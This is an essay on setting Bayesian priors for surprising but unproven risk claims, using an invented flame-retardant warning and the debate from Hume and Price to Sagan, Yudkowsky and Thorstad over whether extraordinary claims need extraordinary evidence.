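# How to Set a Prior on a Surprising but Unproven Risk Claim

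## The question and the arithmetic behind it

The prior probability of a claim, or prior, is the probability a person gives it before counting a particular piece of evidence. The posterior is the probability after counting that evidence. A prior is easy to set when records are plentiful. An insurer who wants the chance of a house fire, for example, can look up how many houses burned last year. Warnings about new technologies rarely come with such records. Many of these warnings are also surprising, and people have long disagreed about whether surprise is a reason for extra doubt.

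In an invented example, an analyst at a building-safety agency gets a memo from a chemist about a flame retardant in a common wall insulation. The chemist argues from the structure of the molecule that it breaks down in damp walls, that one of the products resembles a known kidney poison, and that more than ten thousand residents will fall ill within ten years. Nobody has measured that product in a house or found anyone made ill by it. The memo surprises the analyst, who had always thought the retardant was inert, but she can't find a flaw in the argument. Calling the claim unproven is accurate but doesn't help the agency much, because it has to decide whether to pay for tests in a few hundred homes, and for that it needs some idea of how likely the chemist is to be right.

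### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, is the standard way to combine a prior with evidence. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7-to-5 of winning, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a 7/12 chance. The rule is then one multiplication:

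posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose the analyst starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000 for the chemist's warning, or odds of 1 to 999. She judges that a memo this good is 50 times as likely to reach her if the warning is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 50 to 999, which is a probability of 50 / (50 + 999), or about 4.8%.

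Whole numbers make it easier to see why the answer is so low. If 100 out of 100,000 warnings of this sort are true, and a memo of this quality turns up for half of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, there will be 50 memos about real hazards and 999 about false ones. About one memo in twenty-one would then describe a real hazard.

The ratio of 50 depends mostly on the 1% of false warnings that produce good memos. If every true hazard produced a good memo, the ratio would only double, to 100. If false warnings produced good memos one time in a thousand, it would jump to 500. For a warning that rests on an argument alone, the analyst mostly needs to ask how often a competent chemist could write something equally persuasive about a harmless substance. For arguments from molecular resemblance, that may well be fairly often, in which case 50 is too high. A measurement of the poison in household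 dust would deserve a larger ratio because it would be much harder to obtain if the retardant were harmless.

The posteriors for a few combinations look like this:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 50 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 34% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.1% |

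If two analysts both give the memo a likelihood ratio of 50, but one starts at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 1,000, they will end at 85% and 4.8%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about laboratory science, where people who agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data can still disagree about the result because they disagreed about the hypothesis beforehand.

A prior like the analyst's 1 in 1,000 usually comes from a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. These cases are called the reference class. The analyst might list the additives that builders have put into houses since 1950 and count how many caused a large outbreak of illness among residents. If one in a thousand did, her prior is 1 in 1,000. She might get a quite different figure if she counted only retardants from the same chemical family, so she also has to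 decide which reference class to use.

In medicine, the base rate is the prevalence of a disease, and people often forget to account for it. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Peter Millican (2025) uses the example of a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. If the test for it has an error rate of one in a thousand, both for people with the condition and for people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 999. But someone who tests positive still has only about a one in a thousand chance of having the condition, because nearly all positive results come from the far larger number of people without it.

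### Three claims in one warning

The chemist's memo contains at least three claims, which the worked example simplified to one. The chemist claims that the retardant breaks down into something that damages kidneys (the mechanism), that residents will fall ill within ten years (the timing), and that there will be more than ten thousand cases (the size). A person can accept the mechanism and reject the rest, as most people do with the toxicity of apple seeds.

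Each of these needs its own prior because each has its own comparable cases. For the mechanism, the analyst needs to know how often toxicologists confirm a suspicion based on molecular structure. For the timing, she needs to know how long after harmful materials are introduced the first illnesses appear. The prior for timing also depends on the deadline, since any harm is more likely within fifty years than within ten. For the size, she needs to know how many people such episodes usually hurt. Many harmful materials injure only a few workers in a factory.

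She can multiply the priors if she sets each one assuming that the claim before it is true. Suppose she gives the mechanism a 1 in 10 chance of being real. If it is real, she gives a 1 in 10 chance that illness appears within ten years, and if illness appears by then, a 1 in 10 chance that there are more than ten thousand cases. The product is 1 in 1,000, the prior she started with.

But the memo is nearly all chemistry, so it bears on the mechanism and contains almost nothing about doses, timing or the number of damp houses. Applying the ratio of 50 to the mechanism alone raises its probability from 10% to about 85%. The other two steps stay at 10% each, so the probability of the full warning is 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.1, or roughly 0.85%. The earlier answer of 4.8% was more than five times as high.

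The discrepancy comes from the 1% figure for false warnings. The full warning is also false when the mechanism is real but the harm is small or late, and the chemist would write the same memo in those cases. Counting them lowers the ratio for the full warning from 50 to about 8.5. More chemistry can't raise the probability of the full warning above 1%, because even if the mechanism were certain, the two remaining steps would each have a 1 in 10 chance. The analyst needs different evidence, such as measurements in houses, to go higher.

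The same mistake is easy to make in the other direction. Twenty years of hospital records without a rise in kidney disease would be strong evidence against the claim of ten thousand cases, but much weaker evidence against the mechanism, which could operate at doses too low for its effects to show up in hospital statistics.

### Why the prior should not be zero

If an analyst sets her prior at zero because she finds the memo absurd, no evidence can change it, since prior odds of zero times any likelihood ratio are still zero. Her posterior would stay at zero even if she received the household measurements, the autopsies, and a confession from the manufacturer.

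The statistician Dennis Lindley called the ban on a prior of exactly 0 Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule also forbids a prior of exactly 1, and exempts only statements that are logically true or false. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a probability of one in a million, because someone who gave it zero would not change their mind even if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

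A coin example shows how a prior of 0% can lead to a larger error as evidence accumulates. A stranger has three coins, two fair and one with heads on both sides, and tosses one of them three times, getting heads each time. Someone who thinks the stranger picked at random starts at odds of 1 to 2 for the two-headed coin. Three heads are eight times as probable with that coin as with a fair one, so the odds become 8 to 2, or 80%. Someone who was certain that the stranger picked a fair coin stays at 0%, no matter how many heads come up.

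Evidence can raise a very small prior, unlike a prior of zero. If a claim starts at one in a million, twenty independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, bring it to about even odds, because their ratios multiply to a little over a million. Independence is a strong condition, since twenty newspaper articles about the same memo count as one piece of evidence. In practice, few analysts write zero. They write "negligible" and strike the risk from the list, which has much the same effect if nobody looks at it again.

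### From Hume to Sagan

Most people who resist a surprising warning quote the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" rather than apply Bayes' rule. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the maxim famous in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979), but the idea goes back well over two centuries, to an argument about miracles.

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume began from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". We trust witnesses because experience has shown that they are usually right. But when a witness reports something we have seldom or never seen, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of the world, and the more unusual the reported event, the less force the testimony has. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. If someone told him that a dead man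 had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that the witness had lied or been deceived, or that it had happened.

This is close to a calculation in odds, although Hume wrote before anyone had published Bayes' theorem. Millican calls it "somewhat Bayesian in spirit" and credits Hume with implicitly spotting the mistake people make with rare diseases. He also thinks the maxim fails when a report can be wrong in more than one way, because Hume gives each kind of testimony a fixed strength regardless of what it reports.

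The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace stated the idea in terms of probability in 1814. He called an event extraordinary if it belonged to a class with very few members, like drawing the single black ball from an urn of a million balls, and argued that the less probable the event, the more probable it is that the witness lied or erred. The idea was common after that. Daniel Loxton's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Skepticblog, 2012) collects old versions, including one from an 1824 attack on the Quakers and several from nineteenth-century clergymen who believed that their own miracles met the standard. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for "extraordinary proof", and explained why by comparing a witness who reported seeing two men shake hands last Saturday with one who reported seeing two men float in the air. Sagan's wording had appeared in the *Washington Post*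 by 16 December 1977, according to a message on a linguists' mailing list, *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*.

Written in odds, the sentence is simple arithmetic. An extraordinary claim has a low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a large likelihood ratio. Bringing a claim from 1 in 1,000 to even odds takes a ratio of 999, and bringing one from 1 in a million takes 999,999. Some people find it easier to count in powers of ten. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives a logarithmic form of the rule that works this way, with evidence adding up instead of multiplying. A prior of 1 in 1,000 is three powers of ten short of even odds, and the chemist's memo, at its original ratio of 50, covers about 1.7 of them.

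The translation clears up two misunderstandings about extraordinary evidence. Ordinary observations can supply it if there are enough independent ones, and evidence too weak to justify belief should still change the probability. The memo raised the analyst's probability from 0.1% to 4.8% in the simple version of the example, and it would be a mistake to return to 0.1% because 4.8% is too low for belief. Even odds are a threshold for believing something, and an agency may reasonably pay for tests at a much lower probability.

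### What remains in dispute

None of this settles which claims deserve a low prior. Weinberg (2024) points out in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* that whether Sagan was right depends on what "extraordinary" means, and Sagan never defined it. Truzzi equated it with "unexpected", but Deming (2016) objects in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that this makes it depend on who hears the claim. He would reserve the word for claims that a mass of observations directly contradicts. In his view, the claim that a stone hangs in the air when someone lets go of it is extraordinary, but the claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly never was, because falling stones have neither engines nor wings and so don't contradict it.

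Deming is right that novelty and improbability are different things, but his remedy is too mechanical. He reads Hume as asking for a million and one observations to outweigh a million, whereas Bayes' rule weighs each observation by how hard it would be to get if the claim were false. The astrobiology writer Sean McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong*, gives a neater example of surprise without improbability: every minute, a person inhales a few of the molecules that Julius Caesar breathed out as he died. A breath holds about ten thousand billion billion molecules, and the atmosphere holds about that many breaths, so each breath should contain roughly one of Caesar's. The claim sounds preposterous to people who haven't done the calculation. Hume had a harder case, an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought that the prince "reasoned justly", even though the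 reports were true.

People also disagree about whether surprise should affect more than the prior. Hume wrote that testimony loses force when the fact it reports is strange, and an analyst could take that as a reason to discount the memo as well as the claim. Suppose she started at 1 in 1,000 because the warning was so surprising. If she then cut the likelihood ratio from 50 to 5 for the same reason, she would end at 0.5% instead of 4.8%. That looks like double counting, and critics of Hume have long replied that readers rightly trust a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number, however improbable that number was. Yet Hume also observed that people enjoy marvels and like to pass them on. If false alarms spread more easily when they are startling, surprise is evidence about the memo's reliability, and a lower ratio might be correct.

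## What makes a claim improbable before the evidence

To apply Sagan's maxim, an analyst needs a way to tell which claims start with a low prior. Her own surprise is a poor guide because it depends on what she already knew. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more objective test in *Extraordinary claims*, an Arbital entry now on the wiki of the forum LessWrong.

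### Unsupported detail and deep regularities

Yudkowsky holds that two things lower a claim's prior. The first is detail that no evidence supports yet. The claim that the flame retardant will give ten thousand residents kidney disease within ten years can't be more probable than the claim that something in the insulation makes people ill, because the first is only one of many ways the second could be true. The other is conflict with a deep regularity about causes, such as how a kind of molecule behaves whenever anyone measures it. If the memo claimed that the retardant makes water vanish from damp walls without a trace, the analyst could doubt it without looking up a base rate.

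Yudkowsky traces both criteria to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that halves a hypothesis's prior weight for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. Arbitrary details lengthen the program, as does an exception to physical law that applies only inside one wall. Nobody can calculate these weights exactly, and he offers the criteria as rules of thumb without deriving them.

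He also lists features that people mistake for improbability: extreme consequences, costly remedies, a small number of believers, and a speaker's motive to lie. Carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat even if the result is inconvenient. A stranger who offers to rent out a New York apartment for $2,000 a month may be running a scam, but the claim to own one is ordinary, because plenty of people do. The motive to lie makes the stranger's word weaker evidence but doesn't change the prior. It is also ordinary for someone selling a house in San Francisco to own it, and a buyer who pays to check the title does so only because so much money is at stake.

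The companion page, Arbital's *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, describes a person who urged the board to hire a new employee and heard from a senior colleague a few weeks later that the employee wasn't getting his work done. The person had put the odds of a bad hire at 1 to 4 and gave the report a likelihood ratio of about 10, which raised the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. Demanding more proof just because the conclusion was embarrassing would have been a mistake.

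The rule about extreme consequences holds for mechanisms, but the size of a harm is often part of the claim. A warning of ten thousand cases should start with a lower prior than a warning of ten because fewer episodes of that size have happened. The severity of such an episode is a reason to act or to pay for better evidence.

### Carbon dioxide before the temperature record

Yudkowsky's main example is global warming, as it would look to someone who knows all the relevant physics and ecology but hasn't seen any temperature records. Carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas, so adding enough of it to the atmosphere should trap more heat and raise the Earth's temperature. This person sets a prior by asking whether warming or no warming fits better with how carbon dioxide has behaved in every measurement so far, ignoring how bad the warming would be and how much it would cost to prevent. Warming fits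 better, so the claim is ordinary, and ordinary evidence should be enough to establish it.

An opponent could point out that in the fictional country of Freedonia, the average summer temperature has never passed 30°C. Warming might break that record, so accepting and rejecting the claim both conflict with experience. Yudkowsky gives priority to the regularity about carbon dioxide because a molecule's infrared absorption varies far less than the weather does, and people have measured it much more precisely. Absorption also comes earlier in the chain of causes, since it affects Freedonia's summer temperatures but they don't affect it.

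*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) gives a formula in which the probability of an exception after n ordinary cases falls like 1/(n+2) but never reaches zero. After fifty summers below 30°C, the chance that the next one reaches 30°C would be 1 in 52, or about 2%. But the formula assumes that conditions stay the same. If people have added a great deal of carbon dioxide in the meantime, conditions have changed and the 2% no longer applies.

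Yudkowsky also asks what someone would have to learn if the claim turned out to be false. If the temperature record showed no warming, they wouldn't conclude that the physics of infrared light was wrong. They might suspect that plants had grown faster and absorbed the extra carbon dioxide. That guess is reasonable, but the faster growth would be a new fact, and predicting it in advance needs more support than predicting that carbon dioxide will behave as usual. A claim can therefore be ordinary even when it's easy to imagine ways it could fail.

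However, the physics supports only a fairly modest claim. How the trapped heat affects a summer in Freedonia depends on oceans, clouds and plants, and the behaviour of a single molecule doesn't determine what they will do. "The Earth will warm" therefore deserves a much higher prior than "Freedonia will pass 30°C within ten years".

### When the theory itself is doubtful

Carbon dioxide is an easy case because its physics is well measured. The chemist's memo also relies on how molecules behave, but if many substances that resemble kidney poisons are harmless, the resemblance is weak evidence of harm. Forty years without reported illness in millions of insulated houses might then deserve more weight, although it is only a surface regularity. Deep regularities deserve priority when they are more reliable, as they usually are.

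The analyst can allow for this by assigning a probability to the theory. Suppose the harm is 90% likely if the chemist's theory is right, and only 1% likely, the ordinary base rate, if it is wrong. If the analyst is 99% sure of the theory, the probability of harm is about 89%. If she is 30% sure, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 28%. If she is 5% sure, it is between 5% and 6%.

The same arithmetic limits how far a conflict with theory can lower a prior. Suppose a theory rules out a claim. If the theory has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the claim would then have a 1 in 10 chance of being true, the claim's prior is 1 in 1,000. Setting it at one in a billion would imply far more confidence in the theory than that. Deming points out that Newtonian mechanics seemed to describe nature accurately for more than two centuries before physicists found that it fails at very high speeds.

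Astronomers who search for alien life regularly face this problem. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) treats an overwhelming prior as justified when a lot of earlier data supports it, and as usually inappropriate at the frontier of knowledge. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), an astronomer says he once had a very small prior that another technological species had lived on Earth, because he presumed it would have left obvious traces. His prior is still low, but "no longer very close to zero".

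Deming complains that people call a claim extraordinary without showing that anything contradicts it. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period, the Younger Dryas. They had found iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread fires in sediment of that age. A year later, two critics called the impact hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Deming considers this a misuse of the maxim, because the word is so ambiguous that people can use it to discredit any idea outside the mainstream.

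His definition requires the contrary observations to come from conditions "identical in all respects", so past failures count only if the apparatus was exactly the same. He concludes that the fact that nobody has achieved cold fusion, the production of nuclear energy at around room temperature, doesn't by itself make it extraordinary.

This goes too far, since no two experiments are identical in all respects. Deming exempts aeroplanes from the record of falling stones, but he wouldn't exempt a stone dropped on a Tuesday. Telling these cases apart requires a theory of which differences matter, which brings back the causal regularities in Yudkowsky's test. Nuclear physics gives good reasons to doubt cold fusion even in an apparatus that nobody has tried. Still, Deming's complaint suggests that anyone who calls a warning extraordinary should be able to name the regularity it breaks or the unsupported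 detail it contains.

### Whether opinion belongs in the prior

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses the maxim differently. In *Epistemics (Part 6)* (2023), he criticises effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to try to do as much good as possible. Many of them give high estimates of existential risk, the risk that something will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Thorstad lists these estimates among claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary", and wants much stronger support for them than a few suggestive considerations.

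In Yudkowsky's test, it does not matter how many observers find a claim extraordinary, and Thorstad criticizes him over a related case. Yudkowsky had concluded, largely from reading economics blogs, that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. Thorstad thinks a non-economist would need far more evidence than that to overrule a central bank. He cites Matthew Barnett, who looked at the official figures and found no clear change in Japan's growth trend after the bank loosened its policy in 2013. The general principle, as the software developer Hal Finney put it, is to demand "a high degree of justification for departing from the majority view", and Yudkowsky rejects it.

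In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary. He answered that he meant implausible, and that the question mostly came back to priors. He gave more informative reasons when they pressed him on why a 1 in 6 chance of extinction this century was less plausible than 1 in 600. He said that many species survive for millions of years, and he could name only one mammal that a pandemic had wiped out, a rat on a single island. These base rates would count just as much if everyone disagreed with him.

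Part of this dispute is about what counts as a prior. Yudkowsky means the probability before any evidence, so he treats a scientific consensus as evidence. The analyst means the probability before she reads the memo, which can include what toxicologists already thought. Both definitions lead to the same final probability. Suppose she starts at 1% and learns that a panel of toxicologists has rejected the idea. If such panels reject 20% of true warnings and 90% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 2/9 and the probability falls to about 0.2%. She can use that figure as her prior when the memo arrives, as long as she doesn't count the panel again.

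Treating opinion as evidence is useful because it makes her ask how people's views would differ if the claim were true. A panel that had tested the retardant would probably have noticed if it were poisonous. People who have never heard of the retardant would be equally unworried whether or not it was poisonous, so their lack of concern has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence either way. A consensus also deserves less weight if most of the people in it are repeating one another.

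On this accounting, the opinion of "most observers" is weak support for Thorstad's low prior, since most observers have never examined the estimates. Specialists who have examined the estimates and disagree with them are better evidence, but Thorstad grants that many good philosophers take such ideas seriously. His base rates support the low prior more than these opinions do.

### Required steps and alternative routes

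A claim's prior can depend heavily on its structure. If a disaster requires five things to happen, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each one is likely. If any one of three routes would be enough, each with a probability of 10%, the chance that all three fail is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of disaster. Logicians call the first kind of claim conjunctive and the second disjunctive.

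Both results assume that the parts are independent, which they seldom are. For instance, damp houses might make every step in a chain more likely. Suppose half of all situations are dangerous, with a 95% chance for each step, and the other half are mild, with a 65% chance for each. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to 44%. Now suppose each of the three routes has a 19% chance of succeeding in dangerous situations and a 1% chance in mild ones. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 25%, because the routes now tend to succeed together.

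| How the parts are related | All of five steps at 80% | At least one of three routes at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 27% |
| Sharing a cause, as in the example | 44% | 25% |
| Always succeeding or failing together | 80% | 10% |
| Overlapping as little as possible | 0% | 30% |

None of this applies if the analyst sets each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, as she did with the three claims in the memo. The usual mistake is to judge each step on its own and then multiply the probabilities.

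This mistake can be enormous in a long chain. A reader commenting on Richard Yetter-Chappell's *Rule high stakes in, not out*, a post about humanity's long-term future, objected that a good chance of surviving for a very long time requires a probability implausibly close to 1 for nearly every century. The reader later withdrew the objection. Surviving many centuries is evidence that the danger per century is low, so later centuries should get higher survival probabilities. A hundred independent steps at 50% each have a joint chance of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. If someone instead starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates after each success, the first step still gets 50%, but the whole chain gets 1 in 101.

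Some estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume that existential risk is 10–20% this century, will fall by four or five powers of ten within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad argues that the default probability of this combination is tiny because it is incompatible with countless other accounts of the future. That is a fair point about the combination, but only the 10–20% figure concerns the present danger. The other assumptions affect how much good it would do to survive, so doubting them is no reason to think that extinction is less likely.

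A LessWrong post, also called *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, takes the opposite view of one such danger, arguing that harm from AI is an ordinary claim. It says optimists dismiss this claim because they picture a few scenarios, perhaps from the *Terminator* films, and find those improbable. This is a good argument about harm in general, since many different events would count as harm. It is weaker for extinction, where fewer events would count and each may need a long series of steps.

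Most serious warnings involve several routes to disaster, each with several steps. If each of three independent routes needs five steps at 60%, each route has a chance of about 8%, and the chance of at least one is about 22%. An analyst should also check how the steps and routes were counted, because splitting steps more finely without raising their probabilities makes a disaster look too unlikely, and listing the same route under several names makes it look too likely.

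### Privileging the hypothesis

Sometimes a claim gets far more weight than its structure warrants only because someone has mentioned it. Yudkowsky named this error in *Privileging the Hypothesis*. In his example, police in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with no fingerprints or witnesses. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because it could have been him. Even without accusing Mortimer, the detective has moved him ahead of 999,999 other people for no reason.

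Other detectives then name their own enemies, Frederick and Helen, as suspects. A witness saw a brown-haired person leave the scene, and Mortimer is the only one of the three with brown hair, so the police think he did it. But if 400,000 people in the town have brown hair, his probability of being guilty has only risen from 1 in a million to 1 in 400,000.

Most of the evidence needed to identify the truth is used to narrow the possibilities to a short list. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. If one of a billion boxes contains a diamond, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only another 4 to make one of them more likely than not. Someone who starts with ten boxes chosen for no reason still lacks nearly all of the evidence needed to find the diamond.

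The claim in the chemist's memo may still deserve a prior above 1 in 1,000. Suppose that exactly one of a thousand common additives is dangerous. A campaigner who picks a name at random from a catalogue has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. A chemist who runs all thousand through a test that flags the dangerous one and nine harmless ones, then names one of those ten at random, has a 1 in 10 chance. The agency might receive the same name from either of them, so the analyst should find out how the chemist chose this retardant.

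On the podcast, Leah Pierson gave Thorstad an argument for listening to strange claims. Someone in 1750 could have correctly predicted Moon landings, mass air travel and the end of smallpox, though thousands of equally strange predictions would have been wrong. Thorstad replied that what matters is how likely people are to recognise the rare correct prediction and how likely they are to mistake a wrong one for it. Pierson listed only correct predictions because she chose them with hindsight, whereas a person in 1750 would have had to pick them out in advance.

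Ignorance can also make a particular claim seem more probable than it should. Yudkowsky's example is a creationist who takes biologists' disagreement about the details of evolution as support for intelligent design, although the biologists are only undecided among natural explanations. The analyst could make the same mistake with the retardant. If it might break down into any of twenty products and nobody knows which, that uncertainty is no reason to settle on the one that resembles a poison.

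## Whether surprise counts against a claim a second time

An analyst who gives a surprising warning a low prior has already counted the reasons it was improbable. When good evidence arrives, the conclusion may still seem too strange to her, and she may be tempted to lower its probability again.

Suppose her prior is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100. The odds become 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. She thinks this is far too high for such a strange claim, so she divides the odds by ten and reports about 9%. A prior of about 0.1% would have given the same figure without the division.

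To see what the division assumes, take 100,000 claims like this one, of which 1,000 are true. If evidence this good turns up for all the true claims and 1% of the false ones, it turns up for 1,000 true claims and 990 false ones, so a claim with such evidence has about a 50% chance of being true. The figure of 9% would be right if only about 100 of the claims were true, which would mean her prior was wrong, or if evidence this good turned up for 10% of false claims, which would mean her likelihood ratio was wrong. She should correct whichever was wrong and explain why, or accept 50% if she stands by both.

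The mistake is easy to make in an organisation, where several people handle the same warning. The analyst sets prior odds of 1 to 99 because the claim is surprising, then updates on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. A reviewer divides the resulting odds by ten because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the director does the same. This returns the odds to 1 to 99, so the evidence has had no effect.

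Hume advised his readers to weigh testimony against experience and subtract the weaker from the stronger. In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, the philosopher John Earman (1993) says that this, too, can look like illicit double counting. If the probability of the event is above one half given the testimony, the calculation has already allowed for the risk of lies and mistakes, so there is nothing left to subtract.

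### The winning lottery ticket

Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's essay after Bayes died, wrote the best-known reply to Hume. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of the essay, including all the numerical examples, and part of his motive was to refute Hume on miracles. Price pointed out that people believe a newspaper report that ticket 11,423 has won the lottery, and they don't believe it any less when more tickets are sold, although each extra ticket makes that result less probable.

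Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the wrong winning number one time in ten, with its mistakes spread evenly over all the other numbers. If ticket 11,423 won, the chance that the newspaper prints that number is 0.9. If some other ticket won, the chance that it prints 11,423 is 0.1 divided by 999,999. The likelihood ratio is about nine million, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999,999 into posterior odds of 9 to 1 that 11,423 won. A bigger lottery gives the same answer, because it lowers the prior odds and the chance of this particular mistake by the same factor.

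Improbability as such can weaken testimony in some cases, although Price concluded that it doesn't. Suppose one ball is drawn from an urn of 999 black balls and one white ball, and a witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten reports that it was white. The likelihood ratio is only 9, and the probability that the ball was white is less than 1%. The ratio is lower than in the lottery because every mistake about a black ball produces a report of a white one, whereas the newspaper's mistakes are spread over a million numbers.

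A warning about a technology is usually more like the urn than the lottery, because some ticket has to win the lottery but there may be no poison among household additives. If one additive in a thousand is poisonous, and a chemist who is wrong one time in ten says the flame retardant is poisonous, the chance that it is poisonous is about 1%. The lottery would be the better model if the chemist had searched a catalogue certain to contain exactly one poison. A chemist who finds that poison nine times out of ten, and otherwise names a harmless additive at random, is 90% likely to be right however long the catalogue is.

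Price recognized an exception to the lottery argument. If people heard that the first ticket drawn was number 1, he wrote, they would hesitate to believe it, even though number 1 is as likely as number 1,500. They would suspect a joke or a trick. If just one in a hundred of the newspaper's mistakes falls on number 1, the likelihood ratio for a report of number 1 drops from nine million to 900, and the probability that the report is true drops from 90% to about 0.09%.

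### What makes an event surprising

Since number 1 and number 1,500 are equally improbable, surprise must involve something besides low probability. The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an improbable event is surprising only if it also gives reason to doubt the assumptions that made it seem improbable. This happens when another view of the circumstances, even an implausible one, would have made the event likely.

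Dan Baras, in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, compares two dice, each rolled ten times. The first gives 1642346124 and the second gives ten fives. With a fair die, each sequence has a chance of about 1 in 60 million. But a die loaded to land on five would make the second sequence nearly certain, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 9,999 that the die was loaded this way should end with odds of about 6,000 to 1 that it was. Somebody might also have rigged the first die to produce exactly 1642346124, but that is no more plausible than rigging it for any of the other 60 million sequences, so its prior is tiny.

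Baras notes that Horwich's definition combines two conditions, and that an event can meet one without the other. The first is that the event lowers confidence in the background assumptions, and the second is that a rival hypothesis makes the event highly probable. For example, an event with a 0.06% chance on the usual assumptions and a 0.5% chance otherwise can lower a person's confidence in those assumptions from 90% to 50%, although it was improbable either way. Horwich told Baras that the first condition was his official account.

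Critics say that neither condition captures surprise. Harker, in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), objects, among other things, that people would still be astonished by ten fives, perhaps more so, after an inspection had proved the die fair. Baras replies that this confuses a feeling with a reason to look for an explanation. A lottery winner feels astonished but has no reason to think that anybody fixed the draw. Baras still rejects both versions of Horwich's account, for other reasons.

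The definition can be useful to the analyst without fitting every use of the word. The chemist's memo surprised her because she assumed that the retardant was inert and that chemists seldom write persuasive memos about inert substances. The memo casts doubt on both assumptions. If the retardant isn't inert, it may well be dangerous, and if chemists write such memos more often than she assumed, her likelihood ratio of 50 was too high. Her surprise is a reason to re-examine both assumptions, but she can't tell from it which one to give up. Horwich seems to have concluded that surprise has no evidential weight of its own.

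### When striking reports are less reliable

Price accepted the one good argument for trusting surprising reports less, which is that marvellous stories tempt people to deceive in order to attract attention. Earman thinks this concession is all a defender of Hume needs. Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of one in a hundred million. A devout witness will almost certainly report it if it happens, but the chance that such a witness reports one that didn't happen is surely far above one in a hundred million, so the report is probably false. This calculation includes the miracle's improbability once, in the prior, and accounts for the appeal of marvellous stories separately, in the rate of false reports.

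Selective publication can raise the rate of false reports even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 1% of additives are harmful, and that a study detects the harm 80% of the time and gives a false alarm for 0.8% of harmless additives. A positive result from a single study then has a likelihood ratio of 100. But suppose several teams study the same additive independently, and only positive results get published because negative ones are dull. An analyst who reads in a headline that a study found harm doesn't know how many teams looked.

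| Teams that studied the additive | Chance of at least one positive if harmless | Likelihood ratio of the headline | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 42 | 30% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 13 | 12% |
| 30 | 21% | 4.7 | 4.5% |

With ten teams, the probability is close to the 9% that the analyst got by dividing the odds by ten. This time the discount is justified, because it is based on how many teams looked and what happened to their results. If the analyst commissions one study and agrees to publish it whatever the result, the likelihood ratio is 100 again, even though the claim is just as surprising, and applying the discount to that study would count the surprise twice.

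The unpublished results matter even more than the table suggests. If the analyst learned that only one of ten teams had found harm, the combined likelihood ratio would be far below 1, because nine studies that each detect real harm 80% of the time would almost never all miss it. The headline raised the probability from 1% to 12%, but the full set of results would have reduced it to less than one in a million.

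Surprise can also make a report more reliable. Editors may check a startling result more carefully, and a chemist who works for the manufacturer has good reason to be certain before warning anyone. But editors' checks can fail, as psychologists found in the 2010s. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* describes how Daryl Bem published nine experiments that appeared to show precognition, the influence of future events on people in the present. Other researchers attributed the results to the freedom scientists have in designing and analysing studies, and independent teams failed to replicate the results.

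### What replication projects have found

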